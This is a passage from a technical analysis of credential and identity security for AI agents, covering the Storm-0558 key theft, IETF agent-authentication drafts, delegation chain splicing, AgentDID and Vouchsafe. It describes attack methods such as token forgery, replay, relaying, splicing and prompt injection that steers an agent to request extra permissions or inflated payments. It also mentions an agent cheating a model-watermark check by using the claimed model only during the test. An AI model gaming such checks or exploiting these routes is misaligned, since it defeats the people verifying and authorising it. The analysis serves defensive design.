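Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer. In September 2023, it said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, the copy of a program's memory that a computer saves when the program fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. The board objected that customers had meanwhile judged their risk using a false explanation. A key's owner can't be sure that a replacement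 is safe without knowing how the attacker got the original.

| | Entra actor-token flaw | Storm-0558 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needed | An actor token from a tenant of their own | A stolen private key |
| Which check failed | Whether the token came from the right tenant | Whether the key belonged to the business system |
| Possible reach | Almost any Entra tenant, including the power to create administrators | Essentially any Exchange Online mailbox, and some other applications |
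| Known victims | None | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts |
| Who found it | An outside researcher | A customer |
| Time from report to main fix | Three days | Eight days |

The board called the intrusion "preventable", and its timeline supports that. The key would have been useless to the group if Microsoft had retired it on schedule, and the group could have reached only consumer accounts if Exchange Online had checked tokens correctly.

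### Why short-lived tokens do not contain a stolen signing key

The group had access from at least 15 May until 24 June, when Microsoft invalidated the key. Microsoft then cleared stored data in other systems by 27 June, so the access lasted 40 to 43 days, depending on which end date is used. Even if every token had lasted only five minutes, a program could have automatically signed the roughly 12,400 tokens needed to keep one mailbox open for 43 days.

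The length of the exposure depends on three delays:

- the time until someone detects the theft
- the time the identity server's owner takes to remove the key
- the time until each service stops trusting its own copy of the published key

The last delay exists because services usually keep a cached copy of the issuer's public keys instead of fetching them for every request. Suppose a company detects a key theft after 30 days and removes the key two hours later, and its services cache keys for up to 24 hours. The table compares changes to that arrangement.

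| Arrangement | Longest use of a stolen token | Longest use of a stolen signing key |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens | 1 hour | 31 days 2 hours |
| Five-minute tokens | 5 minutes | 31 days 2 hours |
| Five-minute tokens, theft detected after 3 days | 5 minutes | 4 days 2 hours |
| Five-minute tokens, keys cached for 1 hour | 5 minutes | 30 days 3 hours |

Earlier detection changes the last column most, while shorter token lifetimes do not affect it. Caching still matters once the owner knows about the theft, because a thief who expects to lose access may hurry. The State Department confirmed the intrusion on 19 June and found that the group had accessed six more of its accounts between 21 and 24 June.

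The issuer also has only partial control over cached keys. Wiz warned in July 2023 that applications that had cached the key could still accept forged tokens after Microsoft revoked it, according to Security Boulevard's *‘China’ Azure Breach* (2023). SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Wiz advised customers to check their applications for cached copies and refresh them. A service may also have exchanged a forged token for its own login session, which lasts until the service ends it.

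Microsoft first blocked tokens signed with the stolen key and then replaced the key, according to a statement that Duo quotes. That order matters because the thief would still have access if Microsoft published a new key while services still accepted the old one. Cybersecurity Dive adds that Microsoft revoked all its earlier consumer keys and issued new ones from hardened systems, a sensible precaution when it didn't know how the stolen key had leaked.

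Once the key was no longer valid, Microsoft's own system stopped signing tokens with it, so any new token with its signature had to be a forgery. Microsoft traced the group's activity through its attempts to use these forgeries. It also saw the group turn to phishing almost at once, which suggests that the forged tokens had stopped working.

Removing a key also invalidates the genuine tokens signed with it, so recovery is less disruptive when tokens have short lifetimes. An agent that already renews its token every five minutes can get a replacement as usual, but one that depends on a four-month token may stop until somebody intervenes. The owner must also search the register for users, agents, permissions and credentials that appeared during the exposure, because removing the key does not remove them.

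### Limiting the damage from one key

Storm-0558 signed tokens with its own software. If a hardware security module had held the key and never released it, the group could have signed tokens only while inside Microsoft's signing system, just as an intruder can use a proxy's credentials only while inside the proxy.

Tokens an intruder had already signed could stay valid for years, because the intruder could have chosen their expiry dates. Services can reject tokens with implausibly long lifetimes, and the owner can replace the key. The board accepts that conventional modules may not be able to handle the largest systems, but it still recommends isolated storage for signing keys. These measures would not have stopped Mollema's attack, because Microsoft's own system signed the actor token.

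Carleton's *Workload Authorization Grant* would require agent platforms to use a separate issuer for each customer, which limits how many customers one stolen key can expose. Mollema points to a partial example in Microsoft's national clouds, which run separately from its public cloud and use their own signing keys. He thinks an attacker in the public cloud probably could not have entered the national clouds, but he could not test this.

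Giving each customer a separate key works only if each service checks that a token's issuer matches the customer whose data the caller wants. Exchange Online accepted a token signed with the wrong system's key, and Azure AD Graph accepted a token from the wrong tenant, so neither would have gained much from more keys without better checks. If one system stores every customer's key, a thief who breaks into it gets them all.

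Rotation, the regular replacement of keys, limits how long a stolen key works even if nobody notices the theft. With monthly rotation, the limit is a month plus the time services cache the key. If a theft is equally likely on any day, the thief has about 15 days on average before the key is replaced. A thief who still has access to the key store can take the next key. The board recommends automatic rotation, with monitoring to confirm that it happens. Manual rotation can lapse, as it did at Microsoft, which stopped replacing keys by hand after a bad outage.

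A record of every token issued can expose a forgery immediately. Google reworked its identity system so that, as far as possible, it gives each credential a unique identifier and stores it in a database. A service can then look up each token it receives, and a forged one has no entry. With such a check, Exchange Online could have rejected Storm-0558's first token even though the signature was valid. The lookup adds work to each request. The board also notes that outside services relying on a cloud provider's identity server cannot use this method. A thief who could write to the database could add entries for forged tokens.

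Issuance records would have helped less against the misuse of actor tokens. The actor token was genuine, so it would have had an entry, and the outer tokens never passed through Entra. Microsoft could still have used the records to see which tenant had requested each actor token, then looked for its use in other tenants.

Some cloud providers also put undisclosed details into their tokens, so that a forgery without them triggers an alarm. This stops working once a forger notices the details and copies them. The board also recommends proof of possession, but someone who has the issuer's signing key can still forge a token and bind it to their own key.

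Logs of access to the signing key can help investigators find out how it was stolen, if the logs still exist. The board wants providers to keep these logs for as long as the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. It also wants customers to have free logs of access to their data, kept for at least six months. The State Department's alert ended the theft, but most of the other victims had no such logs to search.

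All these measures assume that an attacker cannot calculate a private key from the public key that services use to check signatures. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the post-quantum standards published by NIST. They did not name the affected algorithms, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect the signatures on tokens.

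## The IETF drafts on agent identity and what they leave open

Services accept whatever a trusted identity server signs, so security depends on how that server decides which agents get credentials and how useful a copied credential would be to a thief. Two IETF drafts address these questions. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, by Kasselman and colleagues, covers agents in general, and Carleton's *Workload Authorization Grant* adapts it for platforms that host many agents for many customers.

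The general draft has six authors, who work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. They brought it to the IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) group. According to the minutes of a June meeting, IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), speakers broadly supported the work, but the chairs wanted to finish the group's existing documents first. Slides for the next full IETF meeting still showed no call for adoption. By 9 September, the group had adopted the draft and renamed it draft-ietf-wimse-aims, after the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), the draft's name for its overall model.

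The last version under the original name is dated 6 July 2026. It defines no new protocol, and its intended status is Informational, so it isn't on course to become a formal standard.

### Agents as workloads

A workload is a running program, such as a web server or a nightly backup job. Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, so a company can give agents credentials through the systems it already uses for its other programs.

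In AIMS, an agent that reconciles a company's accounts every night gets exactly one identifier, such as `spiffe://company.example/finance/reconciler`. The format comes from SPIFFE, a widely used standard for naming programs and issuing their credentials. The identifier proves nothing by itself, because anyone can type it, but the other layers of AIMS build on it.

| Layer | What it settles | For the reconciliation agent |
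|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Which agent this is | The address above |
| Credentials | How the agent can prove it | A short-lived token tied to a private key |
| Provisioning | How the agent gets and renews credentials | The identity server checks the machine and software first |
| Authentication | How the agent proves its identity in a call | A signature made with the private key |
| Authorisation | What the agent may do | An OAuth access token for the ledger |
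| Monitoring and remediation | What the agent did, and whether its access should continue | Logs, and alerts that can end its access |

Policy sets the rules for all these layers, and compliance measures whether the company follows them. Each layer depends on the ones before it, so a carefully limited access token is of little use if the identity server has issued the agent's credential to the wrong program.

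Yaron Sheffer, who co-writes several of the group's other documents, told the June meeting that the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards". In a review he sent the same day, quoted in *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth* (Bu, 2026), he asked for an explanation of when a workload credential is enough and when an agent also needs an OAuth token. A program that calls another within the same company, on its own behalf rather than a user's, might not need OAuth at all. The July text doesn't make this distinction, so two companies could follow it and build incompatible systems.

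### Checking an agent's environment before issuing a credential

The reconciliation agent starts without a password or key, so the identity server looks at evidence about where and how the agent is running, which the draft calls its posture. The evidence might include the machine it is on, the software image it started from and a measurement from secure hardware. If the evidence satisfies the company's policy, the server issues a short-lived credential. It can repeat the checks at each renewal.

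A thief could use a copy of one of Moltbook's long-lived keys from anywhere, but would have to pass the checks to get a new AIMS credential.

The value of the checks depends on the evidence they use, and the July text doesn't require any particular kind. If the server checks only the machine and the name of the software image, a poisoned package such as the malicious LiteLLM release could run inside the approved image and pass. A fingerprint of every installed package could reveal the change, but only if the company hadn't approved the poisoned version. Checks of this kind wouldn't reveal a prompt injection.

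Sheffer also pointed out that a company can check software it runs itself, but may be unable to inspect an agent it rents from another firm or to put a credential into it. The July text doesn't address this case.

Kasselman and colleagues reject static API keys, but only in a note. Sweeney (2026), in *Comments on draft-klrc-aiagent-auth-00*, asked in March for a formal prohibition, but the July text still has the note. The draft is stricter about logging in to the identity server, where agents must use their short-lived credentials instead of a permanent secret. If an older service can't accept those credentials, an agent may exchange its own for one the service accepts, but this doesn't help when the service accepts only a fixed key.

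### Keeping credentials from the model

The July version added the rule that the model must not have access to credentials, after Sheffer had asked for it. According to the draft, the rule prevents the model from using credentials as well as disclosing them. This holds for direct use, but a hijacked model can still use a credential indirectly by requesting a harmful call that relies on it, as with Corvic's vault.

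Bu suggested a stronger arrangement in which a separate component holds the keys and checks each request from the model against a policy, much as CapSeal's proxy does. The July text doesn't require such a component.

Someone also has to decide what that policy should allow. Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task its mission, usually a sentence or two in ordinary language. They expect the agent to work out which permissions it needs before requesting them, but leave the method out of scope. This is a large omission because if an attacker's text influences that planning step, the agent may request permissions the task never required, and every later check will treat them as legitimate.

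### How a stolen token fails

AIMS can make a copied token useless by requiring proof of possession. One of its methods uses a Workload Identity Token, which identifies the agent, and a Workload Proof Token, which the agent creates for a particular request, such as the reconciliation agent's request to read the ledger.

1. The agent program creates a private key and a matching public key. It keeps the private one.
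2. The identity server checks the agent's environment and signs an identity token that contains the agent's identifier and public key.
3. For each request, the agent program writes a proof token and signs it with the private key.
4. The agent sends both tokens with the request.
5. The ledger verifies the identity token with the identity server's published key, then takes the agent's public key from it and verifies the proof.

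Simplified, the identity token might decode to this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://identity.company.example/",
  "sub": "spiffe://company.example/finance/reconciler",
  "exp": 1785243600,
  "cnf": { "jwk": "PUBLIC-KEY-OF-RECONCILER" }
}
```

The proof token is smaller:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://ledger.example/entries",
  "exp": 1785240060,
  "jti": "5be1c09d",
  "wth": "HASH-OF-IDENTITY-TOKEN"
}
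```

The last field is a hash of the identity token, so the proof works only with that token. A thief might find the identity token in a log.

| What the thief tries | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Sends the identity token alone | There is no proof |
| Signs a proof with another key | The signature doesn't match the public key in the identity token |
| Puts a different public key in the identity token | The identity server's signature no longer matches |
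| Copies an old proof from the same log | It has expired, or the ledger has already seen its serial number |
| Sends a fresh proof to another service | The proof names the ledger as its audience |

An attacker who controls a proxy between the agent and the ledger could still hold back the agent's request and use its fresh proof before the ledger has seen it. Kasselman and colleagues warn of this risk, which exists because nothing ties the proof to one encrypted connection. The fields they list for a proof token also don't cover the request's content, so the attacker might be able to change it.

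The draft's other method for individual requests, HTTP Message Signatures, covers more of the request. The agent signs the request's method, its target and a digest of its content, so changing any of these invalidates the signature. In mutual TLS, both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates. That proof applies only to the connection, so it doesn't carry over when a proxy opens a new connection to the service.

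These protections cover the agent's own identity, but the July text doesn't itself require proof of possession for OAuth access tokens. It refers implementers to the existing OAuth security guidance.

### What a compromised host can still do

An attacker who takes over the machine where the agent runs can usually copy the private key or make the agent program sign anything. The resulting proofs are correct and have new serial numbers, so the ledger can't distinguish them from the agent's own. The attacker can also log in to the identity server as the agent and collect access tokens for every service the agent may use.

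Kasselman and colleagues recommend keeping the key in hardware where possible, so that an attacker can't take it away, but they don't require this.

If the attacker has copied the key, their access depends on the identity token that goes with it. Suppose identity tokens last an hour and the agent renewed its token at 11:59. At noon, the company shuts the machine down. The attacker can keep signing valid proofs from another computer until 12:59. After that they need a new identity token, and a good environment check should refuse to issue one to an unknown computer. Any access token they obtained at 12:58 still works until it expires, even if that is after 12:59.

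The identity server checks the environment only when it issues or renews a credential, so a machine that an attacker compromises just after it passes the check keeps a valid credential until the next renewal. Sheffer proposed including fresh evidence about the machine in individual proofs. The July text relies instead on alerts between systems. A service that subscribes to them can learn that an agent is compromised, and must then stop accepting its tokens "without undue delay". Subscribing is optional, and an alert can go out only after somebody notices the compromise.

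### A payment whose amount an attacker can't change

An access token usually covers many requests. A token that lets an agent pay suppliers doesn't specify the supplier or the amount, so a thief can choose both. Kasselman and colleagues recommend keeping such tokens out of a service's internal traffic, where many components might log them.

They do this by exchanging the access token for a transaction token, which is valid for a single transaction. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to send a supplier $4,800. The service has a front end, a fraud checker and a component that releases the money.

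1. The agent sends the request and its access token to the front end.
2. The front end exchanges the access token for a transaction token. The issuer signs the amount, the identity of the user and a unique transaction number into it, along with details such as the caller's network address.
3. The front end passes the transaction token to the fraud checker, and keeps the access token to itself.
4. The last component verifies the signature, compares the signed amount with the amount in its instruction and releases $4,800.

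A thief who copies the transaction token from the fraud checker's log could change the amount in it to $48,000, but the signature would no longer match. If they changed only the payment instruction, its amount would differ from the one in the token. They also couldn't use the token at the front end, because it isn't an access token. They might be able to send the original payment again before the token expired, so the last component should record each transaction number and refuse repeats.

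A transaction token protects the amount from changes only after the issuer signs it. If a prompt injection makes the agent ask for $48,000, or an intruder in the front end changes the figure before the token exchange, the issuer signs the wrong amount and the token carries it unchanged to the bank. A spending cap or a person's approval has to come before the issuer signs.

Under the July text, a user's approval click in the agent's own window doesn't count as authorisation. The agent has to refer the approval to the identity server for a decision, and the server can, for example, send a request to the user's phone. Without this rule, a compromised agent program could falsely report that the user had clicked. Kasselman and colleagues concede that the protocol they suggest for this doesn't fit approvals in the middle of a task very well.

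Sheffer also raised a problem with exchanging a transaction token for a new access token, which a service may do to call another service. According to Sheffer, transaction tokens have no standard field for scope, so it's unclear what the new access token should permit. For instance, the payment service might need a currency conversion from another company. The draft doesn't specify how the identity server would determine from a $4,800 payment that the new token should allow one conversion and nothing else. Sheffer asked that the draft resolve this or at least mark it as an open question, but the July text does neither.

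### How a platform can vouch for thousands of agents

Carleton's draft deals with agents that a customer rents from a platform, the case that Sheffer found missing. The draft is exploratory, and many of its sections are placeholders. Carleton works for Anthropic but does not present the draft as the company's position or plans. It is an individual submission that no IETF working group has adopted.

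On such platforms, a company may create an agent for each chat channel or code repository. The employee who creates one usually can't issue credentials for the accounting system, and the administrator who can issue them doesn't want to do it for every new agent. Carleton writes that all the company's agents end up sharing one credential. The accounting system then can't identify which agent took which action.

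Carleton's solution is for the platform to sign a short statement, called an assertion, about each agent. A company called Acme would use it like this:

1. Acme's administrator tells the accounting system's identity server, once, to trust the platform's issuer for Acme. The administrator also decides which agent properties earn which permissions. For example, agents with the role "responder" may read invoices.
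2. An employee creates an agent on the platform. Nobody registers it with the accounting system.
3. The platform signs an assertion with the agent's identifier and properties, such as its name, groups and roles.
4. The agent presents the assertion to the identity server, which verifies it with the platform's published key and returns an access token.

If Acme has 1,000 agents and uses ten services, it needs ten trust settings instead of 10,000 credentials. When the platform replaces its signing key, Acme doesn't have to do anything, because each identity server fetches the new public key automatically.

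Having a separate issuer for each customer also keeps one customer's agents out of another's systems. If the platform used one issuer for both Acme and a rival, Bolt, an assertion for Bolt's agent would carry a signature that Acme's accounting system trusts. Only a customer field inside the assertion would distinguish the two companies, and every identity server would have to check that field correctly every time. Azure AD Graph failed at a very similar check, and Carleton notes that some cloud services can evaluate only an assertion's subject and audience. With separate issuers, Bolt's assertion fails at Acme because Acme has not chosen to trust Bolt's issuer. Carleton requires separate issuers, while a proposed MCP extension only recommends that each signing key serve a single customer.

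This design makes the platform the root of trust. The identity server must accept an agent it has never seen if the assertion comes from a trusted issuer, and it has no list of Acme's agents to check against. Someone who controlled the platform's signing system could therefore invent an agent, give it any role and receive a genuine access token.

Acme's administrator still has some control, because the platform can only assert an agent's properties, and Acme decides what those properties permit. If Acme doesn't let any property authorise payments, even a hostile platform can't use this route to make them. Acme could also ask the platform to copy its agents into Acme's own directory, where the administrator could look for agents that nobody recognises. Carleton allows this but forbids platforms from requiring it in order to create an agent.

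The assertion is also a bearer credential. In the simplest version, the identity server requires no other proof, so anyone who copies an assertion can exchange it for an access token until the assertion expires. Carleton lists proof of possession as unfinished work.

### Access that remains after an agent retires

To retire an agent, the platform stops signing assertions for it. The example assertion in Carleton's draft lasts 300 seconds. The draft sets no lifetime for access tokens, so suppose they last an hour.

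If the platform signs a last assertion just before noon and then retires the agent, the assertion works until 12:05. The agent could exchange it at the last moment for an access token that works until 13:05. The agent could therefore keep its access for up to 65 minutes after being retired, which is the sum of the two lifetimes.

| Assertion lifetime | Access token lifetime | Longest access after retirement |
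|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 hour | 65 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours |

The sum holds only if the identity server follows the draft's ban on refresh tokens. Services that allow for differences between clocks may add a few minutes. The limit also doesn't apply to someone who has stolen the signing key.

Sixty-five minutes is fine for an agent whose project has ended but far too long for a hijacked one, since the thieves at Binance emptied five wallets in four minutes. Carleton has no way yet to tell an identity server that an agent is permanently gone, and lists this as an open issue. To act faster, an administrator could remove the issuer from the trusted list, but that would stop new tokens for all of Acme's agents, and tokens already issued could still work for up to an hour.

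The general draft is less complete here. Sheffer pointed out that it covered issuing and renewing credentials but not withdrawing them, and the July text still omits withdrawal. Sheffer also wanted retired identifiers kept on record so that investigators could look them up. Carleton's rule that a platform may never reuse an agent's identifier helps with this, because it prevents an old log entry from pointing to a newer agent.

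### Security sections that are mostly missing

The security considerations section of the July text is two paragraphs long. It states that the security sections of all the specifications the text refers to apply in full, and cites two more OAuth guides. Carleton's security section lists seven topics to write about later, including stolen assertions and the platform as root of trust.

The general draft does contain security rules elsewhere, such as a ban on giving credentials to the model and a requirement for tamper-evident logs. It is also reasonable to refer to other documents for threats that belong to them. But combining several standards can create new problems that nobody would find by reading the documents separately.

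One such problem is an outage of the identity server. Sweeney notes that agents with short-lived tokens must renew them there every few minutes, so they all stop if the server is unavailable for longer than a token lasts. If agents renew five-minute tokens as they expire, at evenly spread times, 40% of agents will have lost access two minutes into an outage, and all of them after five minutes. With one-hour tokens, a five-minute outage would affect only about 8%.

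The company therefore has to choose between agents that keep working through an outage and agents that it can cut off quickly. In Carleton's scheme, moving from five-minute to one-hour tokens raises the longest time a retired agent can keep access from 10 to 65 minutes. Sweeney suggests extending tokens during an outage, but that would also extend stolen copies, and an attacker might cause an outage to get the extension. Carleton acknowledges the conflict and asks for assertions to be as short-lived as availability allows, but doesn't resolve it. The July text of the general draft doesn't discuss outages.

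### Delegation from one agent to another

Sweeney commented on the first version on 11 March. The main criticism concerned agents that pass work to other agents. Dana's invoice agent, for example, might ask a document agent to read a scan, and the document agent might ask a translation agent for help. The accounting service should be able to verify that Dana's authority passed through each agent and that none gained permissions on the way. Sweeney identified five gaps in the draft and in the token exchange standard it relies on.

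| Gap that Sweeney identified | What the July text offers |
|---|---|
| No method for verifying a chain of agents | Stable identifiers and logs, which help investigators afterwards |
| No rule that each agent's permissions must fit within those of the agent before it | Advice to request the minimum |
| No standard way to spread a revocation along the chain | Optional alerts, with no deadline |
| No adequate token format for a chain | Fields for the user and the agent, but no format for the agents in between |
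| No method for chains that cross identity servers | A recommended way to exchange a token from one server for a token from another |

Sweeney accepted that a framework could leave these details to other documents and was already writing one, so the criticism was also an argument for that document. But the gaps are real. If the document agent can request everything Dana granted to the invoice agent, an attacker who hijacks the least protected agent in the chain gains as much access as one who hijacks the first.

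Sweeney also pointed to an attack called delegation chain splicing, which Chiradeep Chhaya (2026) had reported to the IETF's OAuth group in February. In a token exchange, a program can submit two tokens, one for the person whose authority will be used and one for the agent that will use it. The standard doesn't require the identity server to check that the two belong together.

Suppose an attacker controls the document agent, which works for many employees. The agent has a token from Dana's task that carries her authority, and a token from another employee's task that identifies the payments agent. It submits both, and the identity server finds each one valid. The server then signs a new token showing the payments agent as acting for Dana, although she has never used that agent. An investigator would be misled about which agent acted, and a service that trusts the payments agent more than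 the document agent might allow requests it should refuse.

One defence is for the server to compare the two tokens. Dana's token names the document agent as its audience, but the other token belongs to the payments agent, so the server refuses the exchange. Chiradeep Chhaya described a way around this check: the document agent first asks the server for a version of Dana's token meant for the payments agent. The server therefore also has to decide whether the document agent may pass on Dana's authority. The comparison is also harder in large services, where a copy of an agent may have a slightly different name from the one in the token.

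The closest thing to a reply came the next day from Jeff Lombardo, who co-wrote the general draft. In an answer to Chiradeep Chhaya, Lombardo mentioned feedback on "another personal Draft" without naming Sweeney. Lombardo thought each identity server should decide which exchanges are too risky, so the token exchange standard needs more guidance but not more requirements. Lombardo agreed that there should be a standard for chains of agents, but in a separate document, and noted that a record of the chain reveals past dealings to every service that reads it.

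Lombardo rejected the Entra flaw as a precedent for splicing because it was caused by an unsigned token and a missing tenant check. Chiradeep Chhaya conceded that the connection was weaker than first presented, and agreed that the complicated cases depend on each deployment. But server operators can't weigh a risk they have never heard of, and Chhaya knew of no mainstream identity server that checked whether a chain was genuine. Chhaya was now mainly asking for the standard to name the attacks. That seems right, because a warning requires no work from implementers and leaves the decision with them. The July text of the general draft doesn't mention splicing.

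Others have since tried to fill the gap. The IETF's *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026) proposes a token field that records the chain in a form that services can verify. In early September, subject lines in the WIMSE mailing list archive (IETF, 2026) still included delegation chains and ways to tie an authorised call to the exact arguments that an agent gives a tool. Tying calls to their arguments would give any tool call the same protection as the $4,800 payment.

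Sweeney's own proposal, *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (July 2026), puts a delegation server between agents and services. When one agent passes authority to another, the server checks that the new permissions are narrower than the old ones and signs a receipt that names both agents and both tokens. A spliced chain would lack a matching receipt. If Dana withdraws her permission, the server has one second to cancel the token concerned and five seconds to cancel every token that descends from it. Tokens last 15 minutes by default, and Sweeney recommends at most five links in a chain.

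The delegation server can revoke access that quickly because it makes the calls to outside services itself, using credentials kept in a vault. This makes it another proxy that holds everyone's credentials. Sweeney argues that the design eliminates credential theft because a hijacked agent holds no credentials to steal, but the flaws in CyberArk's Conjur show that attackers can target the vault instead. An outage of the delegation server would also stop every agent that depends on it, the weakness Sweeney had criticised in March. An attacker who took over the server could use all the stored credentials and sign false receipts, and the proposal's security section doesn't cover that possibility.

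## Agent identity without a central server: AgentDID and Vouchsafe

Anyone who owns or breaks into a central system such as Sweeney's delegation server could act as any agent that depends on it. Two designs do without such a system. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records each agent's public key on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain and none can alter alone. *Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) derives each agent's name from its public key, so a service can verify the agent without contacting anyone.

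### The case against a central server

Anyone who controls a central identity server's signing key can impersonate any agent that relies on the server. Storm-0558 impersonated Microsoft email users this way. If each agent signs with its own private key instead, an attacker has to steal each agent's key separately, and no operator has a key that works for all of them.

The second argument concerns outages. Kuri argues that an attacker can block, spoof or coerce any service that a verifier has to consult, and wants identity checks to keep working in disaster zones, on damaged networks and under censorship. Outages especially affect agents with short-lived tokens, which stop working soon after the identity server does.

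*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) adds that central registration requires a registrar everyone trusts. No such registrar exists for agents that are copied and retired at machine speed across companies that distrust one another. This argument is good when agents deal with strangers, but weaker inside a single company, which already has a registrar it has to trust anyway.

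### How AgentDID identifies an agent

AgentDID uses decentralised identifiers (DIDs), a standardised type of name that owners create without asking a central provider. Each DID leads to a document that lists the DID's public keys.

Suppose a supplier's billing agent wants to send Dana's invoice agent a bill, and the invoice agent needs to know who is asking.

1. The supplier, which AgentDID calls the controller, creates two key pairs. The administrative key can change the agent's DID document, and the operational key signs the agent's everyday messages.
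2. The supplier registers the DID and both public keys on the blockchain.
3. The billing agent sends an issuer, such as an auditing firm, a signed list of claims about itself. The issuer checks them and signs a credential.
4. The invoice agent sends the billing agent a nonce, a random value that it uses only once.
5. The billing agent returns the nonce and its credentials, signed with its operational key.
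6. The invoice agent looks up the DID and verifies the signature and the nonce. It then checks that it trusts the issuer, that the issuer's signature is valid, and that the credential names this agent and hasn't expired.

Simplified, the billing agent's document might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "did:agent:4c91",
  "verificationMethod": [
    { "id": "#admin-key", "publicKeyMultibase": "ADMIN-PUBLIC-KEY" },
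    { "id": "#op-key", "publicKeyMultibase": "OPERATIONAL-PUBLIC-KEY" }
  ],
  "capabilityInvocation": ["#admin-key"],
  "authentication": ["#op-key"]
}
```

The issuer does most of the investigation. It confirms with the supplier that the agent is theirs, tries the agent's tools and runs standard benchmarks. To find out which language model the agent uses, the issuer sends it a new prompt and checks the reply for a watermark, a hidden pattern that some models leave in their text. An agent could cheat on this check by using the claimed model only for the test.

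The invoice agent can also test the billing agent's current state. In a readiness probe, the billing agent might have to summarise a text, look up the date and calculate a hash within a time limit. In a context check, each agent hashes its own record of the conversation and they compare the hashes, which can reveal that one of them has lost part of its record.

### What the AgentDID proof covers

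Xu and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls the network and any number of agents has a negligible chance of making an honest verifier accept a false identity or a false state. "Negligible" means that the chance becomes vanishingly small as the keys get longer. The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures, credentials or watermarks, or find two conversations with the same hash. It also assumes that looking up a DID returns the right key.

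The theorem's model also assumes that the controller and the issuer act correctly, which excludes some of the most likely failures. If a careless issuer certifies an impostor as the supplier's agent, the impostor passes all of the invoice agent's checks. So does a thief who steals the supplier's administrative key and uses it to list a new operational key.

Even under these assumptions, the proof about state has a gap because it treats a false context hash as a forged signature. An attacker who has taken over the billing agent can sign a false hash with the agent's real key. The agent can also keep an accurate copy of the conversation and return the correct hash while following the attacker's instructions, so a hijacked agent with a valid credential remains a problem here too.

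Relaying is another possible weakness. An attacker posing as the billing agent could receive the invoice agent's nonce, send the same nonce to the real billing agent and pass back the signed reply. The reply, as Xu and colleagues describe it, doesn't name the agent that asked for it, so the invoice agent would accept it. The proof covers three ways to forge an identity, but not relaying. Naming the intended recipient in the reply, as the IETF draft's proof tokens do, would prevent this.

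### What the AgentDID prototype measured

The researchers tested AgentDID on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. They ran 100 registrations, which took an average of 15.37 seconds each. Each would have cost about $0.88 on the real network, at average prices for the year to November 2025. A credential took up 1.23 kilobytes.

A complete check of one agent by another took about 13.5 seconds. Authentication and the readiness probe each took about 6.5 seconds, and the context check took less than a second. Most of the authentication time was spent waiting for the blockchain. The total time stayed about the same as the number of pairs of agents running at once rose from 1 to 50, while throughput rose from 0.07 to 3.25 checks a second.

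Xu and colleagues set out to identify millions of agents, but a test with 50 pairs on one machine can't show whether their design would work at that scale. They also argue that central servers become bottlenecks, but didn't test one for comparison. An agent that makes 3,000 calls an hour makes one every 1.2 seconds, so it couldn't go through a 13.5-second check before each call. It would have to authenticate once and then make many calls, and the check would not detect a hijacking that happened during those calls.

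### How Vouchsafe works offline

A Vouchsafe identity looks like `urn:vouchsafe:billing.k7q2...m4xa`. The last part is a hash of the agent's public key. Every statement the agent signs includes the full public key, so a service can hash the key, compare the result with the hash in the identity and verify the signature without looking anything up. The label "billing" proves nothing, because anyone can put it in front of the hash of their own key.

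Agents and people can sign four kinds of statement:

- **Attestation:** a claim or request, such as "create this invoice".
- **Vouch:** an endorsement of another statement for certain purposes.
- **Revocation:** the withdrawal of one of the signer's own earlier attestations or vouches.
- **Burn:** a permanent end to the signer's own identity.

Each service decides which identities to trust and for what. Suppose the accounting service trusts the finance office to create, read and pay invoices. Dana's agent signs a request to create an invoice. Dana's department vouches for the request, but only for creating invoices. The finance office then vouches for the department's statement, for both creating and reading invoices.

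These statements form a graph, and the service looks for a path through it from an identity it trusts to the request. A path permits only what every step on it permits:

{create, read, pay} ∩ {create, read} ∩ {create} = {create}

The service therefore lets the agent create the invoice but not pay it. It never combines permissions from different paths. Each vouch contains a hash of the statement it endorses, so nobody can later substitute another statement.

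### What a thief can do with a Vouchsafe key

A vouch covers one statement, not later ones by the same author. An attacker who steals the key of Dana's agent can validly sign new requests, but the accounting service will reject them unless someone it trusts vouches for them. That protection disappears if the department's software automatically vouches for whatever the agent signs.

The finance office's key is much more valuable. Suppose a thief copies it on Monday. The thief can then sign payment requests directly in the finance office's name. The accounting service accepts them because it trusts that identity for payments and can't distinguish the thief's statements from genuine ones.

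On Tuesday, the finance office discovers the theft. It could revoke the false requests it knows about, but there may be others, and the thief can keep signing more. Its only complete remedy is to burn the identity. Any service that receives the burn statement then rejects everything the finance office has ever signed, including genuine vouches from before the theft. The office has to create a new identity, persuade each service to trust it and issue its vouches again.

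The thief can also burn the identity, because the burn statement needs only the stolen key. This locks out the finance office but ends the thief's use of the key too. Nobody can reverse the burn, and Kuri provides no way to reclaim the identity.

An owner who loses the only copy of a key can't sign a burn statement. Owners could guard against this by signing one in advance and storing it separately, but anyone who found it could then destroy the identity.

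### Why an offline service may accept a withdrawn statement

Suppose the finance office vouches for an agent's request at 9 a.m., a warehouse computer loses its connection at 10 a.m., and the office revokes the vouch at 11 a.m. At noon, the agent presents the request and the vouch to that computer.

| | Statements available | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse computer, offline | Request, vouch | Accept |
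| Accounting service, online | Request, vouch, revocation | Reject |

Both follow the rules correctly. The warehouse computer has no evidence that the finance office changed its mind, and the agent has no reason to supply the revocation. Vouchsafe's software documentation has a similar example, in which a chain of statements is valid until a revocation is added to the set.

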